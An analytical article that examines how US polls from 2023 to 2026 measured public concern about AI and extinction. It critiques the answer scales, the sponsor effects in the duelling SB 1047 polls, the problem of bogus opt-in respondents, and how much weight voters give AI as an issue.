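The poll's answer scale had no option for voters who thought a catastrophe possible but unlikely, and "somewhat likely" was probably the closest. In its story on the poll, *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development*, the Washington Examiner wrote that 7% believed a catastrophe was unlikely, but those people had called it not at all likely.

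The phrase "catastrophic event" is also vague. A respondent could have been thinking of a plane crash or a long power cut, neither of which is close to extinction.

The 76% comes from a question about how concerned people were about AI as a "threat to the existence of the human race". Of those polled, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. The institute reported the first three groups together as the 76% who "believe" AI could eventually pose such a threat. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which broke the news of the poll, also used "believe". The Washington Examiner wrote "worried", which is closer to what people had answered.

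Treating concern as belief is a mistake, but it matters less than it might because someone who didn't believe in the threat at all would probably have chosen "not at all concerned". Still, the question gives no evidence that three-quarters of voters had reached a view about the threat.

The table compares these two questions with two others from 2023 that also used a four-point scale. The Fox News result, reported by AI Impacts, is from a telephone poll of registered voters that asked about AI in general.

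| Poll, 2023 | Subject | Top answer | Second answer | Third answer | Bottom answer | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Concern about AI ending the human race | Very: 19% | Somewhat: 27% | Not very: 23% | Not at all: 17% | 46% |
| Fox News, May | Concern about AI | Extremely: 25% | Very: 31% | Not very: 34% | Not at all: 8% | 56% |
| AIPI, July | Concern about a threat to human existence | Extremely: 24% | Very: 19% | Somewhat: 33% | Not at all: 18% | 76% |
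| AIPI, July | Likelihood of an accidental catastrophe | Extremely: 28% | Very: 25% | Somewhat: 33% | Not at all: 7% | 86% |

About a third of respondents chose the third answer in both of the institute's questions and in the Fox News poll. Fox News labeled that answer "not very concerned" and left it out of its total, while the institute labeled it "somewhat" and counted it. If Fox News had used the institute's label and the same people had chosen it, its total would have been 90% instead of 56%. The questions covered different subjects, so the match is partly luck, but people who want to give a mild answer tend to look for it at a particular position in the list.

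Counting only the top two answers, a majority of voters (53%) still thought an accidental catastrophe was extremely or very likely, while only 43% were extremely or very concerned about a threat to human existence.

But 43% can't be treated as the true figure. In YouGov's April poll, only 19% were "very concerned" about extinction. Putting "extremely" at the top of a scale probably makes "very" seem more moderate, so the meaning of an answer depends on the other options offered. The two polls also surveyed different populations and asked different questions beforehand.

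A lopsided scale is easier to defend for concern than for likelihood. Concern starts at zero and goes up, so one answer for "none" and three for "some" makes sense and helps a researcher separate the mildly worried from the frightened. But an event can be likely or unlikely, and the institute offered three degrees of "likely" without offering "unlikely". The 86% figure for likelihood is therefore weaker than the 76% figure for concern, which got at least as much attention.

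### Two errors in the release

The release's subheading puts the share who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83%, but its text puts it at 86%. The toplines add up to 86%. Rounding three percentages can shift their total by at most 1.5 points, so it can't explain the difference. The 83% may have come from an earlier version of the data, or it may be a typo. The institute's home page still had 83% in November 2026.

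The other error spread further. The institute wrote that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development "compared to just 8% who prefer speeding development up". AI Impacts lists no question with that result. The poll asked voters about pace twice, the second time after giving them brief arguments, and they split 72% to 12% and then 82% to 8%. The institute seems to have combined the first majority with the second minority, which gives a ratio of nine to one. The actual ratios were six to one and about ten to one.

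Axios and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* both reported the 72% and the 8% together. The Washington Examiner, writing on the same day as Axios, reported 82% to 8%. The institute's home page now also gives 82% to 8%, but describes the majority as people who prefer slowing down AI development. Those respondents chose the statement "We should go slowly and deliberately", which a person could agree with while thinking the current pace is deliberate enough.

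Neither error looks like an attempt to exaggerate. The 83% is lower than the correct figure, and the 72% to 8% split is less lopsided than one of the two results it was made from. The institute also wrote that voters supported a federal agency for AI by "more than 3:1" when the split was 56% to 14%, or four to one. The institute was careless with its own numbers, which is a reason to consult the toplines, but merging three answers into one did far more to inflate its headline figures.

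### The long questions

Some early readers, including people who shared the institute's worries about AI, disliked the longer questions, which gave respondents arguments for and against a proposal before they answered. These readers thought many of the paragraphs favoured caution. The usual reply was that the short questions didn't have this problem and produced answers that leaned the same way, and that other pollsters had found much the same.

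The complaint has some force. A question in the later *AIPI Survey* was slanted even though it presented arguments on both sides. Respondents read a case for regulating the present harms of AI, such as misinformation and bias, and a case for regulating future dangers. They then chose between "weaker but known threats" and "more dangerous but unknown threats", and 53% chose the unknown threats against 19% for the known ones. People who want regulators to concentrate on present harms would dispute that those harms are the weaker ones, but the wording of the answers assumes that they are.

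Short questions can be one-sided too. The institute asked people whether they agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted" to regulate themselves, and 82% did. Its fairest short question asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, apparently with matching answers on each side and a neutral one in the middle. On that question, 62% were concerned, 21% were excited and 16% were neutral. The institute called the 62% "primarily concerned", although Axios explained that it included people who were only "somewhat" so. About two weeks later, Pew, which wasn't campaigning on AI, also found more concern than excitement, with 52% more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned.

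A better check is to compare the institute's results with those of other pollsters on a single policy. In 2023, five of them asked Americans about a federal agency to regulate AI.

| Poll, 2023 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 55% | 41% |
| Public First, March | 50% | 23% |
| Data for Progress, March | 62% | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 70% | 21% |
| AIPI, July | 56% | 14% |

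The institute's 56% is the middle figure of the five, and only a point above the one from Monmouth, a university with no stake in the answer. But Monmouth found three times as much opposition as the institute did, probably because few people on the telephone volunteered that they were unsure, while 30% of the institute's respondents took no side. A ratio such as "more than 3:1" makes a result like the institute's look more decisive than it is because it leaves out the undecided.

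Arguments did not always produce very large majorities either. In a release on its policy questions, published after the launch, AIPI reported that 64% of voters backed licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced AI, 65% wanted companies to demonstrate safety before release, and 76% wanted AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin. The most popular of the three, labelling images, has the least to do with catastrophe.

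### Rival polls on California's SB 1047

A much clearer test of how a sponsor can affect a poll came in 2024, when the institute and an opposing business group polled Californians on the same bill within days of each other. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue if a model caused or threatened grave harm and the developer had ignored its plan or fallen short of good practice. The American Prospect reported that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model then known.

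In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024), respondents read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". They also read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies out of the state and hit small developers hardest, and accused its supporters of fear mongering. Of the respondents, 59% were in favour and 20% against. AIPI's *New Poll* announced the result and described the 59% as part of "an overwhelming majority".

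The opponents' poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), took place from 9 to 12 August. Just before describing the bill, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. He then described the bill as creating a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". He told respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people said such rules would push investment and jobs out of California. He included no argument for the bill. It got 28% support and 46% opposition.

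He does not name a sponsor in his memo. The American Prospect reported that the poll was the California Chamber of Commerce's and that the Chamber had publicised the result before releasing the questions.

| Sponsor | Field dates, 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | 65% | 25% | 10% |
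| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the one AIPI had finished four days earlier. Opinion doesn't move that far in a week, so nearly all of the gap must come from what the two pollsters told people. Few respondents can have known much about the bill, and neither published questionnaire includes a question on whether they had heard of it. For most of them, the paragraph on the screen was probably their only information about it.

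A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. Wiener answered, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." He also called it a push poll, which is a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to as many voters as possible. The Chamber's poll was a real survey of ordinary size, but it included a loaded question. The bill did include a new state agency, and when the institute asked about that agency on its own in July, 53% supported it and 13% opposed it. The misleading part was the fines for small startups, because the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on a model.

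Rosenblatt wrote that voters had expressed "great concern" that the bill would hamper innovation and harm jobs, but none of the five questions he published asked whether they were concerned about either. Those concerns appeared in the paragraph he had given them to read.

The institute's own question also needed testing, because a sponsor can bias a question in subtler ways. In September it wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, a blog post by a supporter, called this an adversarial collaboration. The new wording mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included a stronger version of the opponents' case, that the bill might concentrate power in a few companies and damage open-source AI, which they considered essential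 for competition and safety research.

AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that with this wording, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. That support is between the 59% and 65% that AIPI had found on its own. This is good evidence that AIPI's questions on SB 1047 hadn't inflated support by much, and that the Chamber's questions had cut it roughly in half.

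It is weaker evidence of firm opinion. Later in the same questionnaire, respondents read more arguments from both sides, and 54% agreed more with the supporters against 28% with the opponents. They then read the names of prominent people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, and 48% sided with the supporters against 33% with the critics. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The questions weren't identical, which may explain some of the fall, but a real campaign would have given voters this kind of information.

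The institute's results also changed between its own polls, though the sponsor was the same. Between July and early August, support for four of the bill's provisions, among them emergency shutdown and liability for catastrophic harm, rose by nine or ten points each. In late August, according to The American Prospect, the institute found 70% support for the bill, eleven points above its July figure, using a question that began with the same words. The nearly equal rise on each provision looks more like a difference between samples, though some Californians may have warmed to the bill as they heard more about it.

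Even the answers on who should regulate AI differed by sponsor. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought AI safety was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. The institute had asked in July whether California should lead on regulating AI or avoid harsh regulations, with no federal option, and 57% said it should lead. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government alone. Many voters may have preferred a federal law but been willing to accept a state one, which would fit all of these results.

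### The charge against Blue Rose Research

In March 2026 the same complaint came from the other side, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats. In *Polling as Propaganda*, ITIF objected that Blue Rose made people choose between helping American workers, even at some cost to technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs.

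ITIF has a point about that question, which gave no option to someone who thinks AI will make workers richer, just as the institute's likelihood scale gave none to a sceptic. ITIF also objects that Blue Rose led with the 69% of Americans who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to a nearly even split, 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, on the future of AI. This objection is weaker, because a person can look forward to better medical software and still fear a superintelligent AI. ITIF's dismissal of the 69% as an answer to a "science-fiction hypothetical" is an opinion about AI and doesn't show a fault in the poll.

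The survey ended with a test of a political advertisement that claimed AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF said had no credible basis. Blue Rose was measuring how far the advertisement moved voters towards Democrats. Campaigns often run such tests, which show how a message affects people who have just seen it but are weak evidence of what those people thought beforehand. ITIF accepted that the public's anxieties about AI were not manufactured.

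## Pew's measure of general concern about AI

Ten days after the AI Policy Institute finished its July 2023 poll, Pew Research Center began asking 11,201 adults from its probability panel a much milder question. According to Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the question was "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life ...", and respondents could answer "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew randomized the order of the first two options and always put the third last. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 36% felt both equally.

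The question is about daily life, so the 52% does not measure how many Americans feared extinction. Someone worried only about scams and customer-service robots belongs in the 52%. Someone who enjoys chatbots but expects a future system to kill everyone might reasonably choose "equally". The other questions Pew published from that survey covered how much people had heard about AI and whether it helped or hurt in eight areas, such as privacy, car safety and policing. None mentioned extinction or people losing control of AI.

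Pew came closer to measuring fear of extinction when it let people explain their worries in their own words. In November 2021, it asked the 37% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI for their main reason (Pew Research Center, *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, 2022). Of these, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful. That 8% is about 3% of all adults. In June 2025, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, and 17% of those people gave a reason to do with controlling AI (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). That is about 10% of all adults, but the category covers more than AI escaping human control. The man quoted as an example feared that society would be too slow to regulate the technology.

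These shares probably understate how many people had such worries, since someone who wrote about jobs may also have feared losing control of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) marks some questions from its June 2026 survey as held back from publication, so Pew may have asked about extinction more recently.

### The rise from 38% to 52%

Pew's question is still the firmest evidence from 2023 that the public mood had changed. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. Pew used the same wording, answer options and randomly recruited panel both times. Many polling faults distort the level of an answer more than the change between polls. If this question overstated concern by five points each time, the true figures would be 33% and 47%, and the rise would still be 14 points. YouGov's series on extinction began in April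 2023, after the pause letter, so it can't show whether fear of extinction had grown by then.

Chance can't explain the rise either. The margin of error in summer 2023 was 1.4 points. Even if it had been 3 points in December 2022, the margin on the difference would be √(1.4² + 3²), or about 3.3 points, which is smaller than the rise.

Pew Research Center found that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. Growing awareness alone therefore does not explain the increase. The share who had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33%, but in both surveys this group was less concerned than those who had heard a little.

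The 14-point rise in the share who were mostly concerned was less dramatic than it might seem. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mostly excited fell by five, so many of those who moved may have gone from an even balance to mild concern. The three answer options put slight unease and terror in the same category.

The two surveys also can't show what caused the rise. In the time between them, millions of people tried chatbots, the pause letter and the CAIS statement made the news, and schools and employers began arguing about AI. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), which compared Morning Consult polls from 2021 and 2023, also found that Americans had become significantly more wary of AI's effect on everyday life.

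### The same question up to June 2026

Pew has repeated the question every year since, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
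| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs". In recent years it has also interviewed a few respondents by telephone, but in 2025 they were 181 of 5,023, too few to change the national figure much.

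The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023 because opposite changes in two age groups nearly cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Both changes are probably real, since even a 5-point margin of error on each age group's figure would give a margin of about 7 points on a change.

Worry about work seems to be one reason for the rise among young adults. The share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also shows that the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

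General concern about AI is a poor guide to concern about extinction. In 2024, Pew's figure for general concern barely changed, while YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell to 36%.

### More good or more harm

Other pollsters asked in 2023 whether AI would do more good than harm, and their results are much harder to reconcile. Monmouth University (2023) interviewed a random sample of 805 adults by telephone in late January and found that 9% expected more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm.

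| Poll | More good | About equal | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Reports, 1987 | 20% | 29% | 39% |
| Monmouth, April 2015 | 11% | 43% | 42% |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 48% | 19% | 31% |
| Gallup with Bentley University, 2026 | 9% | 52% | 39% |

The answer options explain part of the difference. Monmouth offered three, so people who thought AI would do slightly more good than harm may well have chosen "about equal". Rethink Priorities offered several degrees of good and harm, which let such people choose a mild degree of good instead, and its middle group was 27 points smaller than Monmouth's.

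But even if all 27 points had moved to the favourable side, the share expecting more good would have been 36%, and it was actually 48%. Extra options for degrees of harm should also have moved some people from the middle towards harm, yet the share expecting more harm was ten points lower than in Monmouth's poll. Something besides the number of options must have made Rethink Priorities' respondents more optimistic.

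One possible explanation, as Rethink Priorities suspected, is how Monmouth described AI. Monmouth first told people that AI was "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". It then asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop" such computers, as though AI did not yet exist. People hearing this would probably think of a robot from a film before the voice assistant on their phone. Rethink Priorities also pointed to Monmouth's smaller sample and earlier date.

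The dates make the difference harder to explain, because Pew's series shows public concern growing during 2023, so the April poll should have been the gloomier one. The source of respondents is a more plausible explanation. People who take paid online surveys on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than people who answer telephone polls, even after weighting by age and education. Gallup's results suggest that the description was not the main reason so few people expected more good, since its poll with Bentley University also found 9%, and in 2023 it found 40% expecting more harm. To settle the matter, a pollster would have to give random halves of one sample the two descriptions and the two sets of options.

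People's answers to polls about AI probably depend as much on what they picture when they hear "AI" as on the description a pollster reads out. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 adults in October 2025 whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about. Of those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who had also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People may have made up some of these explanations after answering, but a gap this wide suggests that pollsters can get very different answers by steering people towards chatbots or towards unemployment.

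### A question on extinction from a random sample

Monmouth also asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". It found that 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015. Because Monmouth polled a random sample, its result offers a check on whether YouGov's 46% was due only to its opt-in panel.

The YouGov and Monmouth figures are closer than they look, because 13% of respondents in YouGov's first poll were not sure, whereas Monmouth's interviewers recorded almost nobody as having no answer. Leaving out both groups gives 53% for YouGov and 56% for Monmouth. The wording differed, and Monmouth asked its question after others about job losses, cheating students and armed drones, which may have raised worry. Still, Monmouth's random sample, interviewed two months before the pause letter, was no less worried about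 extinction than YouGov's panel was just after it.

In July, the AI Policy Institute used the same phrase about the human race as Monmouth and got 76%, 21 points more than Monmouth did. Monmouth split its four options evenly, so the institute's lopsided scale probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Careless and dishonest respondents

Opt-in polls have a further weakness. Some people sign up for surveys only to collect the reward and click through without answering truthfully. Pew calls them bogus respondents. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of those from opt-in sources, compared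 with 1% of those from panels recruited by post.

Bogus respondents tended to give approving answers, which distorted the results more than random answers would have. Of these respondents, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the health-care law that he wanted to abolish. Removing them lowered the share who thought the country was headed in the right direction by two points in opt-in panels and four in a crowdsourced sample. Attention checks caught few of them, since 84% passed a question that told them to choose "Silver".

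In 2021 Pew tested accuracy more directly by asking six samples of about 5,000 adults about facts that government records could confirm. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 points for the three opt-in samples and 2.6 for the three probability panels. Among adults under 30, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points. YouGov's first April poll had a margin of error of 0.7 points, but an error of five or six points from the kind of sample used would be much larger. However, answers about fears may not go wrong in the same way as answers about facts, and Pew did not name the companies it tested. YouGov's *Pew Research*, a page on its own website, describes YouGov as more accurate than its competitors in an earlier Pew comparison.

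The error was larger for young adults partly because bogus respondents often claim to be young. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, 15% of respondents in the opt-in samples who claimed to be under 30 answered "yes" to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% on the probability panels. Almost nobody who claimed to be 65 or over did so. One possible reason bogus respondents claim to be young is that recent birth years came first in the drop-down menu. Weighting can't correct this because it relies on the ages respondents report.

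Two other results show how badly opt-in polls can inflate a rare answer. In February 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 told Pew that they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In December 2023, a poll found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies it as an Economist/YouGov poll, so the same company produced the 46% figure. Pew asked its own panel the identical question a month later and found 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*.

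### What a few per cent of careless answers would do

Suppose a share *b* of respondents are bogus and all give the most alarmed answer. If a share *t* of the rest also give that answer, the poll will show *b* + (1 − *b*)*t*. For the Holocaust question to show 20% when the true figure was 3%, about 18% of the supposed under-30s would have to be bogus, which is close to the 15% in Pew's accuracy study.

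The table applies the same formula to three 2023 results and shows what the real share would be for each. It uses 1% for a panel recruited by post, 5% for a typical opt-in panel in the 2020 study, and 8%, which was the share of all opt-in respondents who said "yes" to almost everything in 2021.

| Reported result, April 2023 | 1% bogus | 5% bogus | 8% bogus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% very or somewhat concerned about extinction (YouGov) | 45% | 43% | 41% |
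| 19% very concerned about extinction (YouGov) | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years (Rethink Priorities) | 8% | 4% | 1% |

Even in this worst case, careless answers would leave the 46% mostly intact, but they could account for half or more of the 9%. The real effect was probably smaller, because bogus respondents favour positive answers and it isn't clear that "very concerned" or "likely" looks positive to someone who isn't reading. "Support" for a pause does look positive, but removing bogus supporters who made up 5% of the sample would lower YouGov's 69% only to 67%. Pew accepts in its *Q&A* that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results on what all adults think about a topic, but it warns against relying on opt-in polls for young adults and rare views. It adds that people can now use AI to fake answers in bulk, which makes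 newer opt-in polls more vulnerable than those of 2023.

Probability panels have faults too. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) gives a response rate of 87% among panel members invited to the AI survey, but 3% once refusals to join and departures from the panel are included. In the 2021 study, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, which suggests they had too many politically engaged people. If such people follow news about AI more closely, Pew's 52% could be off by a few points, though the 14-point rise would be much less affected.

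The 2023 results most in doubt are the differences by age. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, against 30% of those 65 and over. If 15% of the younger group were bogus respondents who all said they were concerned, the real figure would be 53%, so bogus answers alone can't explain the gap. But in Monmouth's random sample, older people were more worried, at 61% of those 55 and over against 46% of those aged 18 to 34. With only a few hundred people in each group, that 15-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce, but chance is very unlikely to explain the reversal between the two polls. Older people were also more concerned that summer when Pew asked about AI in daily life. It is therefore uncertain whether the young or the old feared extinction more in 2023.

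## How much AI mattered to the people who said they were worried

Asking people about AI brings it to their attention, so their answers give little idea of how often they would otherwise have thought about it. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds and influences their choices. Pollsters measure it in several ways, and an issue can score high on one measure and close to zero on another.

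The weakest measure of how much an issue matters to people is a rating of their concern or of the priority it should have, because they can give every issue the top mark. Asking them to pick two or three issues from a list is a stronger test, because they have to leave others out, but the list still reminds them that the issue exists. With an open question, people name only what comes to mind. The strongest measure is whether people will give something up for the issue, such as money, convenience or a candidate they otherwise prefer.

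### Worry in daily life

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. It repeated the question in June, days after the CAIS statement appeared. AI Impacts lists the full results.

| How much people worried | April 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the time | 1% | 1% |
| A lot | 7% | 7% |
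| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% |
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |

The share who worried little or not at all was 72% in April and 68% in June. Rethink Priorities estimated a 52% chance that a randomly chosen person in June worried more than a randomly chosen person in April, counting a tie as half. A 50% chance would have meant no change. Americans' day-to-day worry about AI barely changed over seven weeks of news about it, including a warning of extinction from some of the people building it.

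Only 8% worried a lot or more, and the question covered every kind of harm from AI, from lost jobs to extinction, so the share who worried that much about extinction was at most 8% and probably much lower. Yet in YouGov's polls that April, 18% or 19% said they were very concerned about AI ending the human race. If all these polls were accurate, at least one adult in ten was very concerned about extinction when asked but did not worry a lot about AI in daily life.

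The people who worried seem mostly to have had harms other than extinction in mind. In Rethink Priorities' analysis, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry than expecting extinction was. Its analysts suggested that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may feel more able to do something about job loss. They also acknowledged that "more harm than good" might be a catch-all for everything people dislike about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which is about how to mobilise the public on AI, similarly argues that nearer harms raise more concern and that talk of extinction is a poor way to build a movement.

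Rethink Priorities noted that its result has an important limit because it had no comparable figures for other issues. Perhaps few Americans worry a lot in daily life about the national debt or nuclear war either. People can also care about an issue without worrying about it much. For example, someone may have chosen candidates by their positions on gun laws for thirty years without worrying about those laws from day to day.

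### Rating AI against other issues

A month later, between 19 and 22 May, Fox News (2023) telephoned 1,001 registered voters and asked half of them how concerned they were about each of 16 issues. For AI, 56% were extremely or very concerned, the same share as for climate change. Eleven issues ranked higher, from inflation at 90% down to border security and paying bills at 64%. Only white supremacy (54%), attacks by Islamic terrorists (50%) and the coronavirus (32%) ranked lower.

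AI tied with climate change for 12th of 16 issues. Fox News ranked it 11th of 15 in its own story on AI, apparently because it left out "the future of the country", which is not really a single issue. AI was in the lower part of the list in both rankings. The margin of error for the half sample was 4 points, so AI's order among the issues nearest to it is uncertain.

The ranking is more useful than the 56%. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 1,067, so the average voter was extremely or very concerned about nearly 11 of them. Voters' answers therefore reveal little about which issues would affect their votes.

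Fox News also asked voters for their main reaction to AI without suggesting any answers. The most common reaction, given by 16%, was that it was frightening or dangerous. Another 11% thought it was generally a bad idea, 8% didn't trust it and 4% called it a threat to jobs. Some of the 16% may have been thinking of extinction, but the category would also include people afraid of fraud or of driverless cars.

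By March 2026, the share of voters extremely or very concerned about AI had risen to 66%, but Fox News still found nine concerns that ranked higher. The share who called AI frightening or dangerous when asked to react in their own words had fallen to 10%, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), perhaps because more people had used AI by then and had other things to say about it.

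Fewer people called regulating AI a top priority than said they were concerned about AI. At the end of October 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults for Axios to rate 15 possible priorities. Preventing a government shutdown came first. Regulating AI came 11th, with 27% calling it a top priority and another 33% calling it an important but lower priority. In the same poll, 69% said they were concerned about the development of AI, so at least 42% were concerned but did not call regulating it a top priority.

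This question may understate how much AI mattered because it was about regulation, and people can fear a technology while thinking the government can't control it. In that poll, 44% of women and 23% of men said regulating AI wasn't possible.

### Choosing AI as a top issue

In The Argument's 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The Argument reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

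By these figures, expecting extinction also had little effect on people's priorities. If 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% expected it but left AI out, about 2% both expected it and put AI in their top two issues. The other 4% who chose AI must have had different reasons. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the true gap could be as wide as 11% against 4%. Even then, nearly nine in ten people who said AI would probably kill everyone thought at least two other issues mattered more.

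Many of the people who answered "likely" probably did not seriously believe that AI would cause extinction, since they gave the possibility so little weight. Others may have believed it but thought extinction was centuries away, or that no politician could prevent it.

### The most important problem

Each month, Gallup asks a random sample of adults by telephone to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. AI Impacts noted in September 2023 that fewer than 1% named AI.

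Little had changed three years later. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a survey of 1,200 adults conducted from 1 to 19 July, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classified as "advancement of computers/technology", down from 1% in April. The government or poor leadership was named by 28%, immigration by 12% and the cost of living by 11%.

The share of people naming AI as the most important problem returned to 1% in August and stayed there in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. At percentages this small, a few respondents can move the result from "below half a per cent" to "1%". NPR reported in mid-September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged, but Gallup's rounded figure was the same in September as in August.

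Gallup's category does not exactly match concern about AI. It may include people who are unhappy about smartphones or social media, and Gallup could have counted people worried about AI taking jobs under "unemployment/jobs", which 1% named in July. Even if everyone in both categories had been thinking of AI, the total would have been no more than about 2%.

People can have a steady opinion on an issue even if they rank it low in importance. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 adults from a probability panel twice, about four months apart. It used a correlation to measure how consistent their answers were, with 0 meaning the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones and 1 meaning they predict them perfectly. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect people expected AI to have on the country over ten years and 0.66 for how often they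 had used AI in the past month.

People were therefore about as consistent in their opinion of AI as in describing their own recent use of it, and people answering at random would not be. The calculation left out those who weren't sure, and a general expectation is easier to hold steadily than a view on extinction. The result also dates from 2026, when people had much more experience of AI than in 2023. Still, it is evidence against the view of Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, that in public opinion on AI "nothing is stable or stagnant".

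### Naming AI as a cause of extinction without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has used an open question to find out whether people connect AI with extinction. It asks them to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts respondents as aware of the risk if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they mention only "technology".

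The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns on the subject. Its *Paper Summary* describes it as one of the "advocates for minimising existential threats". Its director, Otto Barten, has written that it does media work to raise awareness and proposes regulation, including an international treaty. It would benefit from a finding of either low awareness, which supports its case that the work is needed, or rising awareness, which suggests that the work is succeeding.

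| Date of survey | Participants | Named AI among three causes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch | 7% |
| April 2023 | 350 Americans | 12% |
| April 2024 | – | 15% |
| December 2025 | 300 Americans | 24% |
| 2026, after the summer | 300 Americans | 34% |

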